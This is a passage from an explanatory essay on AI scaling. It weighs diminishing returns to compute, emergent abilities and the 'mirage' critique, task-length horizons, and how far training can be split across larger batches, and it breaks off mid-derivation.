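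The objection is weak against the 100,000-GPU-hour run, which lasted long enough for its curve to flatten. It is stronger against the ceilings that Khatri and colleagues estimated from runs of a few thousand GPU-hours, including some they used to compare training methods.

The choice of measure also affects whether a curve levels off. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) rated agents with Elo, the system that ranks chess players, and found that ratings rose by a constant amount each time training compute was multiplied by a fixed factor. The trend held when extrapolated by up to a factor of 100. Elo has no upper limit, so a player who beats an opponent 99% of the time can still gain hundreds of points by beating stronger ones, even though their win rate against that opponent can rise by only one percentage point.

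## What a fall in error is worth

According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, using ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss. Whether that is a poor return depends on how we measure the benefit. Buyers care about a model's test scores, the length of the tasks it can finish, or the money its work brings in, rather than its loss, and an improvement that looks tiny by one of these measures can look large by another.

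Loss is also only loosely related to the other units. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) point out in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that a model with a lower pretraining loss does not always do better on the tasks people use it for.

### Ord's scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord makes the case for poor returns in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He starts from Kaplan's law, in which loss falls as compute to the power −0.050, and defines accuracy, a, as one divided by the loss. Accuracy then grows as the twentieth root of compute, so the compute needed for a given accuracy is

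C = k a^20

where k is a constant. Doubling the accuracy means halving the loss, which takes about a million times the compute. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as some fixed power of its size, but Ord notes that the powers they have in mind rarely exceed 3. He also points out that GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. Each was perceptibly better than the last, but in most fields people would expect that much, at least, from 70 times the resources.

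Better algorithms do not change Ord's verdict. He cites estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, that each year training compute grew about fourfold and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. Together these increased *effective* compute, meaning compute multiplied by the algorithmic savings, twelvefold a year. But the savings lower k and leave the exponent at 20. Ord compares this to speeding up an exponential-time algorithm by a constant factor, which computer scientists do not regard as great progress.

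If we count only the *reducible* loss, the part above the floor, and use the corrected Chinchilla exponent, the power drops from 20 to about 5.6, which is still steep. The Chinchilla curve bends away from the straight line of a power law because of the floor, and subtracting the floor straightens it. The bend therefore doesn't support Ord's view that the Chinchilla results make matters worse.

The comparison with a constant factor is also too harsh. Making an algorithm three times as fast is usually a one-off gain, whereas k, on Ord's figures, falls threefold every year. Over ten years, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000. In his formula, a twelvefold yearly increase in effective compute raises accuracy by about 13% a year. Those gains compound, though he is right that each one takes another twelvefold increase.

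Ord finds the progress per year impressive, but not the progress per unit of resources. He does not conclude that the laboratories were foolish to scale up. The early advocates of scaling saw that a large company could afford thousands of times more compute than anyone had used, and that a system able to replace much of human labour would repay the cost. Ord adds that revenue may rise much faster than technical measures of quality, perhaps fast enough that each extra dollar spent earns more than the last.

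Similar warnings are older than ChatGPT. Neil Thompson of MIT and three colleagues published "Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns" in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2021. Thompson has since helped work out what diminishing returns would mean for competition between developers.

### Cheap models catching up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, imagine two developers who each begin by spending $1,000 on training. One keeps to that budget, while the other multiplies it by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit from cheaper chips, which give 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make that compute go 2.8 times as far. Effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year for the small developer and 14-fold for the large one. The loss follows a law of the Chinchilla type:

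L = 1.7 + 1070/C^0.155

By this formula, the large developer extends its lead for a little over three years, to about 0.20 nats, when it spends about 70 times as much as the small developer. After ten years it spends over 300,000 times as much, but its lead has shrunk to 0.09 nats because both models are nearing the same floor. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a large budget gives only a temporary advantage.

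This conclusion depends on measuring the lead as a difference. After ten years, the small developer's reducible loss is about 0.10 nats and the large developer's is about 0.014. The difference between them is shrinking, but the ratio is about seven and grows every year. The difference may be what matters to a user with one easy question, while the ratio may matter more in a long task that a single mistake would ruin.

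Gundlach and colleagues do consider tasks with several steps. They convert loss into a score on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and raise that score to the power of the number of steps. The large developer's advantage then lasts longer but still disappears, because their fitted curve has a ceiling of 80%. They chose that ceiling because no model in their data had scored higher. If both models get at most 80% of steps right, both complete a five-step task at most 33% of the time. They acknowledge that the effect would be weaker for tasks on which models are more accurate.

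Their evidence from real models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the gap between the best model overall and the best model priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens has narrowed. But when they compared models by parameter count, their rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed to be constant or widening, a result they call inconclusive. They are also unsure whether the argument covers models trained with reinforcement learning or on AI-generated data, since such models have more to learn than how to imitate human text.

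### Test scores with a ceiling

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) measures returns by plotting MMLU-Pro test scores against training compute. Shukla anchored an S-shaped curve to two models, Llama 3 70B at about 10^24 FLOP and Claude 4.1 at about 10^25, and the curve levels off near 95%. The essay's main finding is that each tenfold increase in compute adds only one or two percentage points, but elsewhere it gives about 12 points per tenfold increase at 10^25 FLOP, 3 at 10^26, and less than 1 beyond 10^27.

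Any such curve must flatten, because no score can exceed 100%. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute multiplied a model's odds of answering correctly by nine, without limit. A model that began at 50% would rise to 90%, then 98.8%, then 99.9%. On a chart, these gains of 40, 9 and 1 points would make progress seem to stop, even though the odds improved by the same factor each time. Shukla reports that three other families of curve gave similar results at high compute, but all three have a plateau built in, so their agreement is not evidence that a plateau exists.

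Shukla also mistakenly uses 0.34 as the Chinchilla exponent for compute. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, 0.34 is the exponent for parameters. Their published constants imply 0.154 for compute, well below Shukla's uncertainty band of 0.26 to 0.42. The fit is therefore weak evidence of a limit on what models can do, but it does suggest that MMLU-Pro has little room left to distinguish the best models.

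### The power law was already the forecast

In November 2024, the economist Scott Sumner argued in Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns* that language models gain less and less from additional text. He wrote that someone who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks would not know even twice as much after reading a hundred more. He quoted a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's Orion model had fallen short of the company's hopes, and that three leading companies were seeing diminishing returns.

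The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied in the comments that this was true but not news, because researchers had already measured the diminishing returns in detail and used the resulting power laws to design the models. Gwern wrote that returns had always diminished in AI and in computing generally, yet computing had become far more important. In *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, Gwern says that people who use the phrase really mean results worse than the known power laws predict.

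The reports about Orion could have had several explanations, only some of which would count against further scaling. Training might have failed for technical reasons, or the model might have predicted text less well than the scaling law predicted. It might have matched the predicted loss without doing better on tests, or done better on tests without seeming more useful to customers. The increase in compute might also have been too small to make an obvious difference. Gwern estimated that earlier GPT generations each used about a hundred times more compute than the last, and would not have been surprised if a tenfold increase brought only a subtle improvement.

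Sumner granted that his scepticism might have been correct for the wrong reason. Gwern's reply answers anyone who treats a flattening curve as a surprise well, but it does not refute Ord, who accepts the forecast and questions whether the improvement is worth the resources. The test is also hard for outsiders to apply, because it requires knowing a model's compute and loss. Gundlach and colleagues had no compute figures for the models they compared, so they used parameter counts instead.

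### How small gains in accuracy lengthen tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measure returns by the length of task a model can complete. Suppose that a task is a chain of steps, that the model gets each step right with probability p regardless of the others, and that one mistake ruins the task. The probability of completing H steps is then p^H. Setting this to one half gives the length at which the model succeeds half the time:

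H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Gain over the row above | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | – | 7 |
| 99% | 9 points | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 points | 693 |
| 99.99% | 0.09 points | 6,931 |

When mistakes are rare, H is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would add less than one point to the score on a test of single steps, but the model could finish tasks ten times as long. Task length can even grow exponentially while the gains in accuracy shrink. Going from 8 steps to 16 requires raising accuracy from 91.7% to 95.8%, but going from 64 to 128 requires raising it only from 98.9% to 99.5%.

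This makes test scores a poor guide to progress on long tasks. But the formula does not include compute, so it does not rule out diminishing returns to compute. If errors per step fell at the same rate as the reducible loss, ten times the compute would make the feasible task only 1.5 times as long, and doubling the length would take 49 times the compute. Task length has no upper limit, unlike a test score, but each equal increase in length would still take more compute than the last. For modest increases in compute to make much longer tasks feasible, errors on the steps that matter must fall much faster than the average loss.

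The calculation also assumes that every step is equally reliable, but Sinha and colleagues found otherwise in their experiments. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even so, the best model, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, fell below 50% accuracy on the totals within 15 turns. If it had been 99% reliable on every turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

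To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns that the model could see. Even when the record had no mistakes, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text itself did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more mistakes. A model that sees its own errors becomes more likely to make new ones, which they call self-conditioning. Larger models completed more turns but still showed self-conditioning. Models trained to reason at length before answering largely did not, which Sinha and colleagues count as a benefit of spending more compute on each answer.

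Other departures from the assumption make the formula's predictions too low. A model that notices its mistakes can correct them and carry on. Reliability can also vary between tasks. Suppose a model never errs on half of its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average is 99%, so the formula predicts that its success rate will fall to 50% at 69 steps. In fact, its overall success rate stays above 50% however long the tasks become.

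The most serious omission for real work may be that some steps are much harder than others. If a project includes one decision that a model gets right 30% of the time and cannot revisit, the project will succeed at most 30% of the time, however reliable the other steps become. In Amdahl's argument about running time, too, the part that does not improve sets the limit.

### Epoch's index and METR's time horizons

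Combining many tests of different difficulty can get around the ceiling on any single test. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this by estimating a score for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. It links the benchmarks through models that were tested on several of them. Globaia, a site that charts the index, explains that the scale is linear but arbitrary. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful.

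According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. It went from 136.6 for OpenAI's o1-mini that month to 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8) for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The best models that do not reason before answering improved by only 6 points a year. In an earlier analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI put the overall pace at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, but warned that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain.

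The index has risen in a straight line over time, with no sign of a slowdown, while compute has multiplied every year. This is what logarithmic returns look like, with each tenfold increase in compute adding about the same number of points. The index also doesn't measure whether the points from 150 to 160 are worth more or less to a user than those from 130 to 140.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit with a more obvious meaning. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Sinha and colleagues cited a doubling time of seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, gives four months.

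Two reanalyses show which parts of this trend are reliable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks taking 30. Above that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check did not test whether METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could make the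 doubling time wrong too.

A set of tasks cannot measure a horizon much longer than its longest tasks. In its November 2026 update, METR therefore added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at judgment than at coding. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

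The same gap may exist between benchmarks and ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that models inside those companies handle much shorter tasks than the charts imply. He writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. A few months at one company cannot establish a new trend, but the data concern work that people wanted done, which METR's original tasks only approximate.

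### Gains per year and gains per unit of compute

These trends are rates per year, whereas diminishing returns concern the improvement from each further unit of compute. To convert between them, we need to know how fast compute has grown and algorithms have improved. Ord's figures were fourfold a year for compute and threefold for algorithms. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses the index itself to estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

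The table divides the yearly gains among these increases, assuming that the index rises by 14 points a year and the time horizon doubles every four months, an eightfold increase each year.

| Assumed yearly growth | Index points per tenfold increase | Growth in horizon per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Compute only: 4 times | 23 | 32 times |
| With algorithms improving 3-fold: 12 times | 13 | 7 times |
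| With algorithms improving 6-fold: 24 times | 10 | 4.5 times |

The first row overstates the return to compute because it includes the gains from better algorithms. In the other two rows, the horizon grows proportionally less than effective compute, so returns diminish even when we measure them by task length. But they diminish far less than we would expect from the loss curve alone. A tenfold increase in effective compute makes the horizon 4.5 to 7 times as long, compared with 1.5 times if errors per step fell only as fast as the reducible loss.

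These figures are rough. The estimate of fourfold growth in compute dates from before 2025 and covers only training, while reasoning models also use more compute for each answer. Reinforcement learning may improve the steps that matter in long tasks without much changing the average loss on text. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the acceleration of 2024 roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Part of the gain may therefore have come from a change in how laboratories used their compute.

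Some recent gains have come with lower running costs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. These are the company's own figures, and the cost is for running the models, which can fall even if training becomes more expensive.

A METR review of Anthropic's internal data bears more directly on training. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason, and very tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.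 That would mean each increase in compute now comes with a larger gain than before. METR cautions that easily checked tasks may exaggerate the improvement, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot check the finding because, before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

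## Whether more compute brings new kinds of ability

The loss formulas do not distinguish between a model that does the same things slightly better and a model that can do something new. Supporters of scaling often say that a large enough difference in quantity becomes a difference in quality. If large models do gain abilities that small ones lack altogether, even a tiny fall in loss could matter a great deal.

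The philosopher Hegel illustrated the idea that a change in quantity can become a change in quality with water, which cools gradually and then freezes all at once. Friedrich Engels later made the idea one of his laws of dialectics. People who apply it to neural networks may mean that large systems follow laws that nobody could easily derive from the behaviour of their parts. They may mean that performance on a task stays at zero and then jumps at a certain scale. Or they may mean only that performance improves steadily but is useless until it passes some level. The evidence for these three claims differs a good deal.

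### Anderson's "More Is Different"

The best-known scientific defence of the slogan comes from physics. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that the same fundamental laws govern all ordinary matter, but denied that anyone could work out from those laws how large collections of particles behave. He argued that scientists need new concepts at each level of complexity, so psychology is not just applied biology.

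One of his examples is a series of molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top. The nitrogen can slip through the base and turn the pyramid inside out, which happens about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide is twice as heavy and inverts a tenth as often. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had seen it invert at a measurable rate, although in theory it must. A sugar molecule has about 40 atoms, and the sugars that living things make never invert. They all spiral the same way, even though the underlying laws are the same for a molecule and its mirror image.

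Inversion doesn't stop at any particular molecule in this series; it just becomes too slow to matter. Anderson also discussed sharp changes, such as the onset of superconductivity, but these are mathematically exact only for an infinitely large system. They can also be very hard to foresee. Physicists had all the fundamental laws they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before they explained it.

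Anderson's argument is a good reason to doubt that anyone can deduce a large neural network's behaviour from its training rule. But it gives no reason to expect larger networks to be more able, since a sugar molecule differs from ammonia but has no greater ability. Anderson himself thought there might be no useful parallel between his simple physical cases and complex biological or cultural ones.

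### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern made the boldest case for neural networks in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay prompted by OpenAI's announcement of GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 was 117 times as large as GPT-2 and had a similar design. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, yet it could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt.

Gwern calls one view the strong scaling hypothesis: once researchers have an architecture that scales, they need only train ever larger networks on varied data, and sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on so many different problems. Gwern attributes a weaker hypothesis to DeepMind, in which researchers must still find the right algorithm for each part of a mind, though each part may need enormous compute.

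The argument for the strong version is based on what a network still has to learn as its loss falls. A network that guesses characters at random has an error of 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common reduces this to about 5 bits, and learning to spell reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. After that, the gains become tiny. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", instead of guessing, lowers the average error by less than 0.02 bits, and tracking whether a character in a story is alive or dead lowers it by even less. Gwern put human performance at about 0.7 bits and argued that closing the remaining gap requires logic, common sense and an understanding of other people's motives.

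If this is right, a flattening loss curve is what we should expect to see as a model starts on the most valuable material.

Gwern also suggested how a skill could appear suddenly. A network can handle sums in its training text by memorising them or by learning to add. Memorising is easier at first, and tens of thousands of memorised sums might take no more room than a general method. But the text contains far more sums than the network could store, so the general method eventually predicts better, and the network may switch to it fairly quickly.

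In the essay, Gwern estimated that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the loss fell by about a quarter. If anything, this correction strengthens Gwern's case, because the new abilities came with a smaller improvement in prediction.

In the essay, Gwern admits having long found the argument hard to believe, because a network might need more text than exists before it learned anything as subtle as logic. Gwern also knew of nobody who had predicted the scale at which GPT-3's new abilities would appear, or who could tell what an even larger model would learn. In a 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern wrote that the curves had still not bent.

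*larger language models may disappoint you*, a sceptical post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that people would make wonderful things with larger models. But it also predicted that these models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. Recent models make its forecast about abilities look wrong, but laboratories improved reasoning partly through reinforcement learning, so their success does not prove that text prediction alone would have been enough.

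### Abilities that appear at a certain scale

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases that seemed to fit the hypothesis. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Performance stays near random guessing up to some scale and then rises well above it. The table gives some of their examples, with the smallest model that succeeded at each.

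| Task | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, helped by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 9 × 10^19 |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Maths word problems, helped by written reasoning | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
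| MMLU exam questions | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

Some techniques behaved in the same way. Training on tasks phrased as instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only at a much larger scale.

Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how extrapolation can fail. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, even at full size. OpenAI's researchers suspected the architecture and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google then trained PaLM, which, like GPT-3, reads in only one direction. A version with about as much training compute as GPT-3 still failed, but one with ten times as much scored well above chance.

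The scales in the table are not fixed. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA scored close to chance. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better, though it was smaller and used less compute. Wei and colleagues suggest better training text and small design changes as possible reasons. Other researchers soon got instruction training to work in a model with 11 billion parameters. An ability that first appears in a very large model may therefore depend more on better training than on size.

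Wei and colleagues also noted that the evidence may be flawed, because a test that gives credit only for answers that are right in every character can hide steady progress. On six of the BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling in small models whose test scores had not improved.

### Partial credit and smooth curves

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) turned that suspicion into a theory. In their model, the tokens of an answer are like the steps of a long task. If each token is right with probability p, all L are right with probability p^L. The table shows this for a ten-digit answer, treating each digit as one token.

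| Accuracy per digit | Wrong digits on average | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The number of wrong digits declines steadily, but a researcher who marks only whole answers sees a model that cannot do the task, followed by one that nearly always can. The size of the test also matters. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time gets one whole answer in a thousand right, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions.

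Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When only exactly correct answers counted, scores on long answers rose sharply with model size. They then marked the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct the answer, and the improvement became smooth. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model scored above chance.

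The researchers could not query most of the other models with claimed emergent abilities, so they looked at published results. Over 92% of the claimed cases on BIG-Bench used either exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives full marks if the model gives the right option the highest probability and nothing otherwise. When they replaced the multiple-choice grade for LaMDA with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities, the jumps disappeared. They also made small image networks that improved smoothly appear to gain an ability suddenly, by giving credit only when a network classified several images in a row correctly.

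This is strong evidence that many of the published jumps in ability came from how the tests were scored. Schaeffer and colleagues allowed that some emergent abilities in language models could be real.

### Objections to the mirage argument

Pass-or-fail measures matter because people often need the whole answer to be right. A bank, for example, cannot use an account number with one wrong digit. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly under a pass-or-fail measure but gradually under a finer one. It may as well count for a buyer, but the finer measure is much better for forecasting, because someone who had tracked accuracy per digit could have seen the rise coming. Pass-or-fail results therefore support the claim that steady gains can suddenly become useful, but not the claim that such changes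 are unpredictable.

Metrics that give partial credit can also measure the wrong thing. Token edit distance penalizes a wrong last digit in a sum as much as a wrong first digit, though the last digit may put the total off by 1 and the first by a billion. A model could improve its edit distance by learning how long the answer should be and which digit it tends to start with, without getting any better at adding.

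If errors per digit fell only as fast as the reducible loss does in the corrected Chinchilla formula, cutting them from 20% to 1% would take about 20 million times the compute, and the rise from 11% to 90% would be gradual. But GPT-3's scores rose sharply across models that differed in size by a factor of 500. Errors on arithmetic must therefore have fallen much faster than errors on text in general, and the choice of measure cannot explain why.

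For multiple-choice tests, the mirage argument depends on the further assumption that many questions flip from wrong to right at about the same scale. A small change in probabilities can flip the grade on a single question from zero to full marks, but if the questions flipped at different scales, the average score would still rise smoothly.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for thresholds by plotting models' scores on 12 tests against loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (two collections of exam questions and two of maths word problems),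 every model scored at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores rose.

To answer the mirage argument, Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions with smoother measures. The probability that models gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score did improve before that point, but it can improve without any gain in accuracy. With four options, a model that puts all its probability on one option at random has an average Brier score of 1.5, and a model that gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75, where lower is better. Both are right a quarter of the time. Some of the smooth progress that Schaeffer and colleagues found in LaMDA could likewise have come from spreading probability more evenly across the options.

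The multiple-choice format does not seem to explain the threshold, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, rose from the beginning. Du and colleagues suspect that the four tests are harder. They did not apply smoother measures to the word problems, so exact-match scoring may still explain part of that result. The threshold of 2.2 depends on their training text and tokenizer, so another laboratory's models could have a different one.

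In Du and colleagues' curves, scores start to climb gradually once loss falls below 2.2 instead of jumping, so a model that has just crossed that threshold can still improve. Models with equal loss got equal scores, so a small model trained on more text can cross it too. Du and colleagues point out that LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute and less than a tenth of the parameters.

The dispute is still open. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes emergent abilities as ones that appear suddenly, then immediately presents the argument that the suddenness is a mirage.

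### Sudden learning in small networks

Small networks provide clearer evidence of abrupt learning, because researchers can look inside them. The best-known case is grokking, in which a network learns its training examples perfectly while doing no better than chance on new ones, then learns to get the new ones right after much more training. The size of the network does not change, so grokking is a threshold in training time.

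Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small transformer that had learned modular addition (adding on a clock face) in this way. It first memorised the examples, then gradually built a circuit that added numbers using sines and cosines. The circuit formed well before the scores on new sums jumped. This resembles the switch from memorising to adding that Gwern imagined for GPT-3, except that the small network had only one task to learn. Du and colleagues suggest that a language model may likewise master one pattern, such as addition, while it still has much to learn from the rest of its text.

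A language model's average loss can fall smoothly even if its abilities appear suddenly, because the model learns many skills and each may arrive at a different time. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis of this kind, by Eric Michaud and others, in which a network becomes able to do a task once it has learned every skill the task requires.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in small language models. These changes appear even in continuous measurements of the models' internal workings, so exact-match scoring cannot have caused them.

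Depth can also create a threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve unless it has enough layers, and harder versions of the task require more layers. Its author calls this a very strong counterargument to the mirage claim. The result proves that some thresholds are real, but not that the ones Wei and colleagues collected have the same cause. Extra layers must also run in sequence, so they add running time that more processors cannot remove.

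### How well test scores can be predicted

Attempts to forecast test scores from smaller models often fail, as we would expect if abilities often appeared without warning, though such emergence is only one of the reasons. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tests from an earlier project and found that scores followed a simple, predictable trend on 18 of them, or 39%. On each of the other 28, scores stayed flat and then took off, got worse with scale, rose and fell, were too noisy to extrapolate, or had no visible trend.

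Some of this irregularity came from how the experiments were set up. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one project but improved cleanly in another, which had used a different number of answer choices. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the trend vanished when the models covered too narrow a range of losses. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training datasets seemed to give better results at the same loss. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods might remove some of these problems.

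Recent work suggests that forecasts can be more reliable under controlled conditions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that test scores are noisier than loss, but cites work in which accuracy followed simple power laws in compute when the training set-up was held fixed. It adds that training after pretraining can shift scores substantially with no change in pretraining compute. A forecast based only on pretraining compute may therefore miss a large part of the improvement.

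*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the formula with a small neural network. The network forecasts a model's later scores from its scores in the first 20% of training and the probabilities it gives to 256,000 individual tokens. Across 66 tests, the network's average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for S-shaped curves fitted to average loss, even though the researchers gave those curves the true future loss. The curves' errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar families of models as on familiar ones.

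So average loss discards information that helps predict abilities, and abilities seemed unpredictable partly because forecasts relied on average loss. But the models in this test had at most 12 billion parameters, and the forecasts covered the rest of a training run that had already begun. That is easier than predicting, before training starts, what a model a hundred times larger will be able to do.

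### What a threshold would change

Contrary to what the argument from diminishing returns assumes, ability can grow quickly while loss falls slowly if it improves only once loss drops below a threshold. In Du and colleagues' experiments, models did no better on exam questions as their loss fell towards 2.2, then improved with every further reduction. A laboratory whose model is just above such a threshold would gain more ability from its next increase in compute than from the last, even though the increase would lower the loss by less.

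However, a threshold would not remove the limit on running time, and past thresholds do not guarantee future ones. Wei and colleagues note that some abilities may never appear, especially on tasks very unlike the training text, and that others may appear but level off before they are good enough to use. Even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models failed at dozens of BIG-Bench tasks.

If more thresholds lie ahead, the compute needed to reach them depends on how they are spaced along the loss curve. Suppose a laboratory starts at Gopher's compute, with 0.157 nats of reducible loss by the corrected Chinchilla formula, and a new ability appears each time the loss falls by another 0.03 nats. The first ability would take 3.3 times Gopher's compute, and the next three would take 4.5, 8 and 28 times the compute of the one before. New abilities would soon require impractical amounts of compute. But if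 each one required removing the same *fraction* of the remaining reducible loss, say 19%, then each would take 3.3 times the compute of the one before. Gwern's examples, in which subtler skills are worth ever smaller fractions of a bit, suggest something closer to the second pattern, but they are illustrations and do not measure the spacing.

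## How far training can be split across larger batches

If each new ability takes several times as much compute as the last, a lab must either wait longer for each model or do more computation in the same time. Extra chips speed up only the work that can be split among them, and gradient steps have to run one after another.

A laboratory can, however, use a larger batch of data at each step, which gives more chips work to do at once and, up to a point, reduces the number of steps the run needs. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 example in which Goyal and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. They raised the batch from 256 images to 8,192 and the number of GPUs from 8 to 256. With 32 times as many GPUs, training was 29 times as fast, taking one hour instead of 29, with no loss of accuracy.

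### How a larger batch replaces steps

Ideally, the software would compute the gradient over all the data the network could be given. In practice it estimates the gradient from a batch, and a small batch gives a noisy estimate because a few examples are not representative. If the noise is much larger than the true gradient, ten steps with small batches go in mostly random directions. The random parts largely cancel, leaving a small movement downhill, and the true gradient hardly changes along the way. The software could therefore get nearly the same result by computing all ten gradients at the starting point, in parallel, averaging them, and taking one step ten times as long.

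Splitting training across larger batches stops helping once the batch is large enough to average out most of the noise in the gradient. More data would give nearly the same gradient, and a longer step would overshoot because the slope changes as the parameters move. The software therefore has to take the step and then measure the gradient at the new position.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this reasoning into a formula. The simplest case has a single parameter. Let g be the true slope of the loss, h the rate at which the slope changes, and s² the variance of the slope between individual examples. A batch of B examples estimates the slope with variance s²/B. If the software moves the parameter by ε times the estimated slope, the loss changes on average by

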